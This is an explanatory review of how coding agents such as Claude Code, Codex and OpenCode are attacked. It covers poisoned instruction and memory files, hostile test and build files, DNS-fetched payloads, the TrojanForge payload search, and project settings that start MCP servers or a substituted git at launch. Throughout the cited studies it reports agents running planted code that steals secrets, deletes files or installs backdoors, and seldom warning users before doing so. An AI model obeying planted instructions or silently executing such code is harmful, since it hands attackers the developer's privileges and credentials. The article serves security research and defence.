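# Attack surfaces of coding agents with memory, tools and write access to repositories

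## How a coding agent turns text into actions

A coding agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can read a project's files, run commands and edit code. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode. Older programming assistants suggested code for a person to accept or reject, whereas an agent edits code and runs commands itself. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *SKILLSHIELD* that agents act with the developer's own privileges, on machines that hold credentials, build systems and version history.

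A coding agent's attack surface is the set of places where an outsider can put text or code that changes what the agent does. This surface is large because the agent's work involves reading source files, documentation, bug reports, error messages and notes from earlier sessions, and the user has never met most of the people who wrote them.

### One request through the loop

Suppose a developer opens a project and types "fix this bug". The model can only produce text, so the harness does everything else. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* defines the harness as the layer around the model that provides its tools and manages its input. The harness also enforces permissions. It first builds the context, which is all the text the model receives at a given step.

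*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives the order of the text in Codex's prompt. The system message comes first, followed by the definitions of the available tools and the base instructions. Next come a description of the sandbox (the limits on which files and network connections a command can use), any instructions from the developer's own configuration, further guidance that Codex gathers from several sources, and the current folder. The developer's three-word message comes last.

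Some of this material comes from files that other people may have written. An instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, holds standing guidance on how to build and test a project and which conventions to follow. When a session starts, Claude Code loads the CLAUDE.md files in the working folder and in every folder above it. It loads those in subfolders once the agent accesses a file there. A memory file, such as MEMORY.md, holds the agent's notes for later sessions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of this file, whichever limit comes first. Some systems instead use retrieved memory, which means they store entries from past sessions and select a few for the current task.

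Skills and MCP servers are two kinds of extension for a coding agent. A skill is an installable folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts. The model initially receives only the skill's name and description, and loads the full instructions when a request seems to need them. An MCP server is a program that gives the agent more tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to them.

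Once the context is complete, the harness sends it to the model, which returns either a final message or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request for the harness to do something, such as run the test suite. The harness carries out the call, appends the output to the context and sends the updated context back to the model. To fix failing tests, for example, Claude Code might run them, read the error, search for the relevant source files, read and edit those files, and run the tests again. The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool call.

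Wu and colleagues write the agent's next action as `a_i = M(P ⊕ h_<i)`, where M is the model, P is the system prompt, `h_<i` is everything that has happened before step i, and ⊕ means joining text end to end. The set of tools, T, then returns an observation `o_i = T(a_i)`, which becomes part of the history. One weakness is that M takes the history as a single piece of text, even though it can contain the user's request, a stranger's source file and the output of a command.

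Planted text also persists across steps. Codex resends the whole conversation with every model call, so a sentence that entered at step three is still in the model's input at step forty. When the context nears its size limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary. In Claude Code, that summary may lose detailed early instructions, including a user's warnings, but the harness rereads the CLAUDE.md at the project's root from disk, so any malicious instructions in that file return in full.

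A coding agent's tool calls go through a permission check before they run, often without a person involved. Claude Code's manual mode asks before file edits and shell commands, but recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in an automatic mode, where a classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones instead of asking. The technical restrictions also have gaps. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from MCP servers must enforce their own restrictions.

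### Why the model cannot reliably tell who is speaking

Harnesses label each item of text they send to the model with a role. In the interface that Codex uses, the roles in decreasing order of priority are system, developer, user and assistant. Tool output has its own label, and developers train models to use it as information without obeying any instructions in it. Models have learned a tendency to follow this ranking, but no mechanism enforces it.

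In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and can sometimes get the database to run it. Programmers can completely prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's entry separately, so that the database engine can't interpret the entry as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it uses all of its input to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word). He concludes that prompt injection may never be eliminated in the way SQL injection was, and that designers should treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that a less privileged party can trick into using its privileges.

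Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) support this architectural argument with measurements in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped each of a set of ordinary web passages in the markers for five different roles, then trained a classifier to identify the markers from the model's internal activations. Since the passages were identical across roles, the classifier could learn only the markers' effect on the activations. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model whose internals anyone can inspect. The classifier scored the model's reasoning as reasoning at 85% on average. When they removed every marker, the figure was 83%. When they marked the entire conversation as user text, it was 85% again, and the same passages scored only 2% as user text. In this conversation, the style of a passage affected how the model internally represented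 its role far more than the harness's label did.

Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out secrets, the success rate rose with the measured level of this confusion, from 2% at the lowest level to 70% at the highest. This correlation could have other causes, but a further test provides stronger evidence. It used an attack that imitates the model's own reasoning. When another model rephrased the forged reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the characteristic style, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The models in these experiments date from 2025, and better training may since have made models rely more on the labels. The results still show that a model can score almost perfectly against familiar attacks without tracking the source of its text. In one agent test, most of the models fell for an ordinary planted command in 0 to 2% of trials, but all of them fell for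 the same command in 56 to 70% of trials when forged reasoning was attached.

Claude Code delivers the contents of CLAUDE.md as a user message, and OpenCode loads AGENTS.md as system context. If an outsider edits one of those files, the harness gives the outsider's text a high rank, so even a model that applied every role label correctly would follow it.

### Indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and at first mostly described people typing hostile instructions into a chatbot themselves. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of attacks in which the user is innocent and the hostile instructions arrive in material that the system retrieves. They named this indirect prompt injection. In the case of a coding agent, an outsider places instructions in content that the agent reads while working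 for someone else. For example, an agent diagnosing a failed build might open a bug report containing instructions to download and run a script.

The 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and applications built for testing. Much of its catalogue applies to coding agents with little change. An attacker can plant text in a web page or code repository and wait for a system to retrieve it, send the text directly by email, or trick a user into pasting it. A short planted instruction can direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, which keeps the visible text short. The paper compared processing untrusted text to executing arbitrary code, and it predicted injections that copy themselves into memory or spread from user to user like a worm. It predates today's agents, which have access to a shell and a developer's credentials.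 By January 2026, Maloyan and Namiot had listed 42 distinct techniques against these newer agents in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026). The techniques cover direct manipulation of input, poisoned tools, weaknesses in the protocols that connect tools, and instructions in images and other media.

Attackers can exploit the same abilities that make an agent useful. An agent that explores a project on its own will open files its user has never looked at, and these may contain planted instructions. A chatbot that follows such an instruction produces a misleading answer, whereas an agent can run a command. According to David C, the damage to plan for is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) describes an experiment in which a test framework called AIShellJack loaded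 a poisoned rule file, which is a kind of instruction file, gave the assistant a normal coding task and recorded the commands it ran. The hijacked assistants could map out a project's folders in search of sensitive files, and the attack worked with both Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Memory can keep a planted instruction active across sessions. If the agent copies the instruction into its notes, the harness will load it in the next session, even if the original file is gone. Without memory, the instruction stops affecting the agent when the session closes, unless the agent reads the same content again. Write access lets the instruction affect other people and machines. An agent that can commit to a shared repository can change an instruction file that every colleague's agent will load, or alter code that a CI runner executes. CI runners are machines that automatically perform a repository's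 build, test and release jobs, often with secret credentials that no individual developer's laptop holds.

### Who attacks whom

In most cases researchers study, the user is the victim. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, assume a well-meaning developer who clones a repository and gives an agent an ordinary task. The attacker has changed files in that repository through an accepted pull request (a proposed change) or a contributor's stolen account, but does not know how the developer will phrase the task or what is on the developer's machine. Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, add malicious maintainers and compromised dependencies as possible sources of attack. Their attacker can write or rename files but cannot alter the system prompt or intercept network traffic.

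The attacker starts with only some text in one place and cannot see what happens to it. The victim may also be someone other than the person using the agent. If the hijacked agent belongs to a project's maintainers and can influence a release, the people who install that release are harmed. Four questions make it possible to compare cases that otherwise look different.

1. Who can write the content? Anyone with an account can usually file an issue on a public project. Changing its instruction file takes an accepted pull request, a stolen account or a dishonest maintainer.
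2. How does it enter? The harness loads some files at the start of every session. Other content matters only if the agent happens to open it, or if a tool returns it.
3. With whose privileges does the agent act? The same planted sentence threatens a student's laptop in one place and a company's release credentials in another.
4. How long does the effect last? A tool result normally lasts for a session, an instruction file for as long as it stays in the repository, and a MEMORY.md until someone edits or deletes it. A stolen password works until its owner changes it.

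### Persuading the model or using the harness

Indirect prompt injection works only if the planted text leads the model to produce the tool call that the attacker wants. Some attacks, such as those that use hooks, skip this step. A hook is a command in a settings file that the harness runs at a set event, such as the start of a session or just before a tool call. Anthropic warns that command hooks in Claude Code run with the user's full permissions. The model does not choose to run them and may receive no sign that they ran.

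Hooks run without needing the model's approval, so Anthropic recommends them to developers who want to block an action whatever the model decides. The model treats an instruction file only as guidance and may not follow it. An attacker who can write to the settings file can also exploit hooks. Better model training does not protect against this, since the model's approval is not needed, so the harness has to provide the protection. In an interactive session, Claude Code holds back all hooks from settings files until the user confirms in a dialog that they trust the folder. In its non-interactive mode, which scripts use, it shows no dialog and treats the folder as trusted.

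Many real attacks fall between these extremes. When a user asks an agent to run a project's tests and one of the test files is malicious, the model chooses the command its user requested, and that command runs the hostile code. An attacker can also combine the routes by persuading a model to write a settings file that the harness will later apply. The distinction still helps a defender decide whether to examine the model's judgement or the rules by which the harness starts programs.

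### What an attack success rate measures

Whether an attack through the harness works depends mostly on the harness's version and settings. An attempt to persuade the model can succeed in one trial and fail in another, so researchers report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Some also report an alert rate, the share in which the agent warns about the planted content or refuses it. One trial can count towards both if the agent gives the warning after running the command.

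Day and colleagues treat an attack's success rate as the product of two factors. Reachability is the share of sessions in which the agent opens the file containing the planted instruction, and compliance is the share of those sessions in which it obeys. They planted the same instruction, to run a harmless script, at the top of the README file in 100 open-source repositories, then asked an agent (OpenCode with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b) to explain each codebase. In the least modular repositories, the agent opened the file in 92% of sessions and complied in 48% of those, for a success rate of 44%. In the most modular ones, it opened the file nearly as often, in 86% of sessions, but complied in only 31% of those, for a success rate of 26.5%.

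Other details affected the result as much or more. On a subset of ten repositories, instructions in source code succeeded in 38% of sessions when they were two folders deep and in 8.5% when they were four folders deep. A security policy in AGENTS.md cut the success rate of an instruction in the README from 25.7% to 10.2%. Compliance with a plain instruction fell from 8% at the top of the README to 2% at the end, but when the instruction had imitation role markers, compliance rose from 6% at the top to 20% at the end. Even within this paper, compliance with a plain instruction at the top of a README was 8% in one test and between 31% and 48% in another that used more repositories. In the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, changing only the user's task changed the success rate by a factor of up to 4.5.

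Experiments also differ in what counts as a successful attack. Day's team required two marker phrases from the planted script to appear in the command's output. Zhu's team required a secret to arrive at a mock server. If an agent ran a hostile script but the script failed to send the data, the attack would succeed only by the first standard. Success rates of 40% in one paper and 10% in another are therefore very weak evidence about which agent is safer. The useful comparisons are within a single experiment that changes one thing at a time.

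An attack with a low success rate can still pose a serious risk. An attacker who poisons a popular repository can try the attack on every agent that opens it. At a success rate of 2%, the attacker would compromise about twenty machines in a thousand sessions.

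## Repositories that lead an agent to run hostile code

In June 2026, researchers at Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN) showed how an attacker could take over a developer's machine through a project the developer had asked Claude Code to set up. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a public repository in which every file looks routine and none contains the hostile command.

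The project's setup instructions are to install some packages and then run an initialisation command. The project's code fails until someone has run that command, and the error message gives the command as the fix. The command starts a setup script, which looks up a text record in the domain name system (DNS, the internet's directory of site names) and executes whatever text comes back. Claude Code installed the packages, tried the program, got the error and ran the suggested command. The attacker's DNS record held an encoded command that connected the machine to the attacker's server, which let the attacker run commands with the developer's privileges. The developer saw two lines reporting a normal setup.

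Code review missed the hostile command because it was never in the repository. The attacker can also replace the command at any time by editing the DNS record, which leaves no trace in the project's history. However, the script visibly takes text from an outside server and executes it, and a reviewer who knows that pattern can reject the script without seeing the text. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore go too far when they conclude that no scanner would ever catch the attack.

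Claude Code missed the hostile text for a different reason. The command it chose to run appeared only to initialise the project, and the text arrived two steps later, when a script fetched it through a DNS lookup. The model chose each command here, whereas a hook runs without the model choosing it. But nothing in the repository told the model to ignore its user, and a person who followed the same setup notes would also have lost control of the machine. The agent increases the existing risk of running a stranger's install script because it repairs errors without stopping, so a developer who might have read the script first has no chance to do so.

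Hall and Engelbrecht give no model version, number of attempts or permission settings, so their demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* reports their main recommendation, that agents should show what a command will actually execute. To do this reliably, an agent would have to fetch the outside text once and run the same copy it showed, since a server can return harmless text to the first request and hostile text to the second.

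### Measuring how often it works

*"Your AI, My Shell"* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced AIShellJack, a test framework that loads poisoned rule files into coding assistants. In an early measurement cited by Day and colleagues, its attacks succeeded 84% of the time against the assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Those attacks gave the model explicit orders. Later work has also tested attacks closer to 0DIN's, in which the hostile code sits in files that the project runs anyway and the text contains nothing addressed to the model.

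In August 2026, Zhu and colleagues published a benchmark called CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos). They took 20 popular open-source projects, five each in Python, JavaScript, C and Java, including the React web framework and the Requests library. In each project they planted code that reads a secret from a file on the machine and sends it to their mock server. They counted an attack as successful if the secret arrived. One version of the payload put the hostile command directly in a file that the agent was likely to execute while working. In the other version, that file called a script several folders deeper, which contained the command.

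The researchers then varied three things that an innocent user controls: the task, the wording of the request and the agent's skills. The user asked the agent to prepare the project's environment, run its tests, fix a real bug or add a feature that someone had requested. The planted code was in a build configuration file for the first task and in a test file for the other three. The researchers worded each request neutrally and in three other styles: chatty and vague, terse and incomplete, or vague and full of typos. The agent had no skills, ordinary productivity skills from GitHub, or those skills plus security rules, such as a ban on executing unverified code.

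Each combination ran once, for a total of 20 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4. Codex could carry out any operation without asking for approval. A language model judged whether Codex had warned about the planted code. People checked 192 of these judgements and counted 20 warnings, the same number as the model.

| Task | Location of planted code | Attack success rate (95% interval) | Alert rate (95% interval) |
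|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Test file | 45.5% (41.1–50.0) | 9.4% (7.1–12.3) |
| Prepare the environment | Build configuration | 24.9% (21.2–28.9) | 34.9% (30.7–39.2) |
| Add a feature | Test file | 14.8% (11.9–18.2) | 1.5% (0.7–3.0) |
| Fix a bug | Test file | 8.6% (6.4–11.5) | 1.3% (0.6–2.7) |

These intervals are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if the runs were independent, when the 480 or so runs per task came from 20 repositories, 24 from each. This hardly affects the comparison between running tests and fixing bugs, because the gap between them is so wide.

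Zhu and colleagues describe the gap as 4.5-fold, but their figures of 45.5% and 8.6% differ by a factor of about 5.3. The factor also varies widely with the agent's configuration. With no skills, the rates were 44.7% and 4.4%, a tenfold difference. With skills and security rules, they were about 43% and 12%, less than a fourfold difference. The ranking of the tasks is therefore more informative than any single ratio.

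### Why a poisoned test file passes

An agent runs test code because the user asked for the tests. Tests have legitimate reasons to start servers, launch other programs and make network requests, so a planted line that does one of these things looks less odd there than elsewhere. When a test fails, the agent edits something and runs the tests again, which gives the planted code another chance to execute.

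Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two runs on Axios, a JavaScript library for network requests. In the first, Codex was preparing the environment and treated the configuration file as something to check. It noticed a suspicious command that would run before installation and warned the user. In the second, Codex was running the tests, so it treated the poisoned setup file as part of the test machinery and kept fixing and rerunning.

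The averages show the same contrast. In the runs without skills, Codex opened the planted file in 86% of environment tasks and 72% of test tasks. When it did, the attack succeeded 26% of the time in environment tasks and 51% of the time in test tasks, and Codex raised an alert 36% of the time in environment tasks and 11% of the time in test tasks.

These percentages also imply that Codex ran the hostile code without opening the file that held it in 11 of the 48 successful attacks during environment tasks and 12 of the 71 during test tasks. The build tool or test runner loaded the file automatically. A model better at spotting hostile code would not have helped in those runs, since the code never entered its context.

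Zhu and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two tasks to the agent's goal: it audits files when preparing an environment and executes them when running tests. Their experiment can't establish this, because the planted code was in a different kind of file for each task. The bug and feature tasks provide a partial check because they also used test files. Their alert rates were even lower, at 1.3% and 1.5%, although the researchers state that running tests has the lowest alert rate in every configuration they compared. Codex may overlook code in test files whatever its goal, or it may seldom have opened the planted file during the bug and feature tasks. The researchers report how often it opened the file for the environment and test tasks, but not for the other two. Planting the same line in the same file under both goals would help separate the effect of the goal from that of the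 file.

An agent can run hostile code even during a security audit. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a demonstration in which Claude Code and Codex were asked to test the security of a library and ran a hostile program planted in it.

The success rates for bug fixes and new features are low probably because the agent runs the planted test less often, not because it is more vigilant. An agent that changes one part of a project may run only that part's tests and never reach the planted one. When it does run the planted test, it usually won't tell the user.

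### The user's wording and security rules

Wording had a smaller effect than the task. Attacks succeeded in 25.8% of runs with neutral prompts, 26.5% with typos, 21.1% with chatty prompts and 20.5% with terse ones. After adjustment for task and skills, only the terse style differed significantly from the neutral one (p = 0.036). Even this result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers selected styles that already appeared to matter. They had sorted real prompts from social media into 15 styles, tried all of them on part of the same benchmark, and kept three whose results differed most from those of the neutral wording.

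Zhu and colleagues give two conflicting explanations for why terse prompts are less risky. In their results, they suggest that an incomplete request makes Codex explore the project more thoroughly and so discover the planted code. In their case study, they say Codex does less work. On a keyboard firmware project, a terse request led to 37 tool calls and two test commands, compared with 52 and six for the neutral wording, and Codex stopped before it reached the planted test.

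The benchmark's other measurements support the second reason. If Codex had been discovering more, it should have opened the planted file more often and raised more alerts with terse prompts. Without skills, it opened the file in 82.5% of terse runs and 83.9% of neutral ones, and its alert rates were 10.6% and 11.8%. It also completed fewer tasks with terse prompts across the whole benchmark, 54.7% against 62.3%. Developers who write vaguer requests are therefore less exposed mainly because the agent completes less work.

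The researchers also see a trend towards fewer alerts when a prompt contains typos, but it is probably noise, because it reverses with GPT-5.5 in Codex and with GPT-5.4 in OpenCode. In the runs without skills, prompts with typos produced 13 alerts and neutral prompts produced 19, in about 160 runs each.

Security rules raised the alert rate without a clear fall in successful attacks. With no skills, Codex raised an alert in 10.5% of runs and the attack succeeded in 22.6%. With skills and security rules, the figures were 14.8% and 22.3%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to warnings that often come after the planted code has run. This is plausible, since Codex had permission to do anything and a warning could not stop a command already under way. But they don't report how many runs had both an alert and a successful attack, which would test the explanation.

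The flat average also hides changes in opposite directions. From the setting with no skills to the one with security rules, the success rate fell from about 30% to 19% for preparing the environment but rose from about 4% to 12% for fixing bugs. The rules probably did not cause most of that rise, because ordinary skills alone had already raised the rate to about 10%. Adding the rules to ordinary skills lowered the success rate on three of the four tasks, by one to eight points. Each figure rests on about 160 runs, so the rules may have a modest protective effect that the benchmark is too small to measure well.

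The security policy that Day's team put in AGENTS.md did much better, cutting successful attacks by more than half. The difference between the two attacks may explain this. In their attack, the planted sentence was an instruction to run a script found in the repository. The policy forbade running such scripts, so the model could obey it and still finish explaining the codebase. In CIPR, the hostile code runs when the agent does what its user asked. To comply fully with a ban on unverified code, Codex would have had to either inspect everything the tests load or refuse to run them.

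### The same attacks on other agents

Zhu and colleagues repeated the runs without skills on three other combinations of agent and model.

| Agent and model | Attack success rate, all tasks | Attack success rate, running tests | Alert rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 44.7% | 10.5% | 36.8% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 23.0% | 41.9% | 12.8% | 29.1% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 7.7% | 13.1% | 6.0% | 20.6% |
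| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 6.6% | 12.2% | 8.5% | 0.0% |

Codex was no safer with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5.4. Running tests was the riskiest task for all four combinations, although in OpenCode it was only slightly riskier than preparing the environment (13.1% against 12.2%).

Zhu and colleagues call Claude Code the most resistant, but the last column lists no completed tasks for it in 610 runs, which casts doubt on this. Either Claude Code was failing early, and so would have avoided many attacks by accident, or the check for completion was broken. The completion figures are also inconsistent between tables. For the same Codex runs without skills, one table gives 36.8% and another gives 64.3%, so only comparisons within a single table are safe.

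Evidence that security rules make agents raise alerts more often comes almost entirely from Codex with GPT-5.4. In smaller sets of runs, GPT-5.5 raised alerts at the same 12.5% rate with and without the rules. OpenCode and Claude Code raised no alerts in 1,188 runs with skills, about half of which also had security rules. Since both had raised alerts without skills, a measurement fault seems at least as likely as a real drop to zero.

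### The layout of the repository

CIPR varied the user's choices and kept the planted code fairly constant, while Day and colleagues used one request, one model and one planted instruction, and varied the repository around it. Instructions in deeper folders succeeded less often, mainly because the agent opened fewer of the files. It opened the planted source file in 86% of sessions when the file was two folders deep. At three folders deep, the success rate was more than a third lower, at 24%, although the agent still followed the instruction in about 40% of the sessions in which it opened the file. At four folders deep, that share fell as well.

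This apparent protection applies only to instructions the model has to read. Code that a build tool or test runner loads can run from any depth in the repository, and the deeper payload in CIPR relied on this. Day's results therefore don't show that hostile code in a remote folder is less dangerous.

Attack success rates also varied by programming language, from 22% for Java repositories to 50% for Ruby. Projects whose behaviour depended more on configuration files were less susceptible, while the extent of their tests made no significant difference. Day and colleagues recommend modular code as a lightweight defence, but they compared existing projects and did not restructure any. Modular projects differ from simple ones in language, size and documentation, any of which could have produced the difference in success rates. Day and colleagues also claim that every feature they varied changed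 the success rate by at least a factor of two, but the rates for their least and most modular groups differ by a factor of only about 1.7.

Day's team added a prefix to the name of each project's main folder that announced a prompt injection test, and the success rate changed by only three points, within the margin of error. When the model mentioned prompt injection in its reasoning, it took the name as a description of the project's purpose. Uncommitted files are a less obvious clue but may matter more. Git, the version control system, lists them, so an agent that checks the repository's status can see which files someone has just planted. Day and colleagues did not measure how much this lowers success rates, but they saw it change the order of the agent's tool calls, and they recommend committing planted files before the test begins.

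### Attackers who can try again

The studies by Zhu and Day used attacks that were fixed in advance. A real attacker can test a poisoned repository privately, find out why the agent rejected it and try another version. Yang, Hou and colleagues automated this process in October 2026 with a system called TrojanForge, described in *Trojan Horse*.

TrojanForge first gives the target agent an ordinary task on a clean repository and works out which parts of the code the task will execute. It then tells a reviewer running the same model as the target that the repository contains malicious code, and asks the reviewer to rank those parts by how suspicious they look. TrojanForge hides its payload in the parts the reviewer ranked least suspicious. It tests four disguised versions on the target and, if all four fail, uses the target's account of what looked wrong to design the next four. It stops after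 three rounds.

Yang and colleagues used 136 repositories and four agents. Their payloads stole secrets, deleted files, replaced security settings or installed a backdoor (a hidden way for the attacker to get in later). TrojanForge found a working version for 384 of the 536 combinations of repository and payload, or 71.6%. This figure isn't comparable with the 22.6% that Zhu's team measured for Codex, because it counts a combination as a success if any of up to 12 versions works. The 384 successes took 3,855 trials, or about ten each. But the attacker runs these trials on a private copy, and the victim receives only the version that worked.

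The search made a large difference. Against an agent running DeepSeek's V4-Flash model, attacks using a single disguise at a random location stole secrets in 2.9% of cases and never deleted files. The full system stole secrets in 76.5% of cases and deleted files in 44.1%. Across all four agents, it installed backdoors in 96% of attempts, changed security settings in 79%, stole secrets in 56% and deleted files in 55%. The researchers suggest that theft is harder because the code has to contact an outside server, which gives the agent more to notice.

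Many of the successful disguises exploited how little of a project an agent inspects. Some hid the payload in a long chain of similar functions, while others placed it hundreds of lines from the code the user wanted changed. Another surrounded it with fake records of a security audit. Human reviewers might look in the same places as the model. When five security experts ranked suspicious locations in 50 repositories, their first choice matched the model's 98% of the time.

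The researchers then tested the successful repositories on other agents and models. Changing the model in the same harness shifted the average success rate by 22 to 31 points, while changing the harness with the same model shifted it by at most 9 points. They concluded that an agent's security depends mainly on its model.

CIPR suggests the opposite, since attacks on the same GPT-5.4 model succeeded 22.6% of the time in Codex and 7.7% in OpenCode. The two experiments may conflict less than they appear to, because Yang's team made all four harnesses use the same tool protocol, which would remove some of the differences between them. In CIPR, OpenCode completed fewer tasks than Codex and so may have executed less of the planted code. Zhu's team let every agent act without approval, so their comparison excludes permission checks, the part of a harness most directly responsible for stopping a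 command.

Some newer models resisted the replayed attacks better. Under matched conditions, attacks succeeded in 55.7% of cases with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and in 28.4% with its successor GLM-5.3. However, TrojanForge had not tailored any of those attacks to GLM-5.3, and results for Claude Opus 4.8 show that tailoring can make a large difference. Repositories designed to fool other agents succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 28% to 29% of replays, whichever harness it ran in. When TrojanForge attacked Claude Code with Opus 4.8 directly, it found a working version in 64.7% of cases. The rate was higher because TrojanForge could both tailor the attack and try up to 12 times, as could an attacker who buys access to the same agent.

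## Project settings that start programs when a folder is opened

Settings files can take effect sooner than a poisoned test file, which does nothing until someone runs the tests, because the harness acts on settings as a session starts. Teams keep these files in the repository so that everyone on a project has the same tools, and the files can define hooks and MCP servers. The definition of a local MCP server includes the command that starts it. Anyone who can change the file can therefore choose a command that runs on other people's machines before the model has read anything.

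### One prompt for everything in the folder

In May 2026, the security firm Adversa AI published tests of how four command-line agents handle such files. Utevsky's *TrustFall* describes a repository with two short configuration files. One defines an MCP server under an ordinary name such as "linter", and the other approves that server on the user's behalf. A developer clones the repository, starts the agent and accepts a prompt to trust the folder. The harness then starts the server outside any sandbox, with the developer's full privileges. The server can read SSH keys, cloud credentials and the source code of other projects, even if the model never calls it. The hostile code can be part of the server's definition, where a scanner that checks only script files will miss it.

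All four agents started the server as soon as the user accepted the prompt. They preselected the answer that grants trust, so the user only had to press Enter once to accept. The prompts differed in how much information they included.

| Agent | Warns about MCP servers | Lists each server | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
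| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Claude Code 2.1 and later displays the prompt "Is this a project you created or one you trust?", with a note that the agent will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". Earlier versions displayed a warning that the project's MCP file could execute code, and included an option to trust the folder with MCP disabled. Anthropic removed both.

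Claude Code runs non-interactively on a CI runner, usually through Anthropic's official GitHub Action, so nobody sees a prompt. The action also enables the project's MCP servers automatically, so an attacker needs only the file that defines the server. If a workflow runs the action on a stranger's pull request, the stranger can start a program on the runner and read any credentials the runner holds. Utevsky demonstrated this on a repository that Adversa owned, with a secret planted in the runner's environment variables. The number of exposed public projects depends on whose pull requests they let the action process and which credentials they give the runner.

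### Defects that ran code before the prompt

Unlike TrustFall, an earlier flaw in Claude Code took effect without waiting for the user's answer. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three findings that the security company Check Point reported to Anthropic between July and October 2025.

The first concerned hooks. The researchers wrote a harmless hook that opened the calculator at the start of a session. The trust prompt at the time mentioned executing files "with your permission", so they expected Claude Code to ask again before running the hook, as it did for shell commands. Instead, the calculator opened as soon as they accepted the prompt. Anthropic fixed this in August 2025 with a clearer warning.

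That warning also covered MCP servers, so the researchers looked for a way to avoid it. They found the same settings that TrustFall would later use, which let a repository approve its own servers. With these in place, the calculator opened on top of the trust prompt before the user had answered it. This second finding is listed as CVE-2025-59536 in the public catalogue of known software flaws. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) gives a different advisory number from the one Donenfeld and Vanunu give for the hooks finding, which confirms that the CVE does not cover the hooks. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), from the Spanish cybersecurity institute, lists a severity of 8.7 out of 10 and a fix in version 1.0.111. Anthropic made the servers wait for the user's answer, but it still let repositories approve their own servers.

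The third finding let an attacker steal a user's API key, the secret that identifies their account to Anthropic, without running a hostile program. A project's settings could change the address to which Claude Code sent its model requests, and Claude Code sent some requests, each containing the key, before the user had answered the trust prompt. With the key, an attacker could read and alter files that the user's whole team had stored in a shared workspace. Anthropic fixed this in December 2025 by holding back all requests until the user confirmed. According to Utevsky, Anthropic fixed another defect in March 2026, in which a project setting made Claude Code skip the trust prompt.

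### Other programs that start before the first request

OpenAI has added a second user decision for hooks in Codex. Since version 0.129.0, Codex has recorded a hash of each hook's definition and skipped the hook until the user has reviewed that exact definition. Hooks from centrally managed settings are exempt. The check stops a new or edited hook from running silently, but the hash does not cover the contents of any script the hook calls.

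Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes two ways to get the same result without a hook. In Codex, the researchers defined an MCP server in the project's configuration, and Codex started it once the user trusted the folder, with no second review. In Claude Code, they used the project settings, which can change the list of folders the computer searches for programs. Claude Code automatically runs Git at startup to collect information about the repository. The researchers put a program named "git" in the repository and changed the list so that the computer would find it first. Claude Code ran this program, which passed each request on to the real Git, so the session continued normally.

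Datadog tested only these two agents. It also lists editor tasks, development container settings, startup files for programming languages and ordinary executables as places where a project can hide code. Blocking dangerous settings by name would leave gaps, because each program interprets environment variables in its own way. This limits Utevsky's proposed fixes. He recommends that Claude Code ignore three settings when they come from inside a project and ask separately about each new MCP server. Both changes would obstruct TrustFall, but neither would stop the substituted Git.

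### Whether accepting the prompt is consent

Anthropic declined Utevsky's report because it considers that a user who accepts the trust prompt consents to the project's entire configuration. On this view, the security boundary is working as designed if a server starts after the user accepts, but is violated if the server starts before the user answers, as in CVE-2025-59536. Utevsky tested the other three agents only after this reply. He decided that reporting to individual vendors no longer made sense because they all shared the convention, and he does not report a position from Google, Cursor or GitHub. Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment when Help Net Security published *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*.

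Anthropic's position is clear and easy to apply as a rule for sorting bug reports, and Datadog's findings lend it some support. A project can run code in so many ways that a prompt listing only its MCP servers could give false reassurance. Datadog advises treating the decision to trust a project like running its setup script, which is close to what Anthropic says the user has agreed to.

The prompt doesn't tell the user this. The word "here" suggests that the agent's reach ends at the folder, but an MCP server can read the user's files anywhere on the machine. Some developers will also open an unfamiliar project to ask the agent whether it is safe. Without the old option to disable MCP, they have to let the project's servers start first. Codex sometimes warned the user in the CIPR benchmark, but a model can't give a warning in time if the server starts before the first request.

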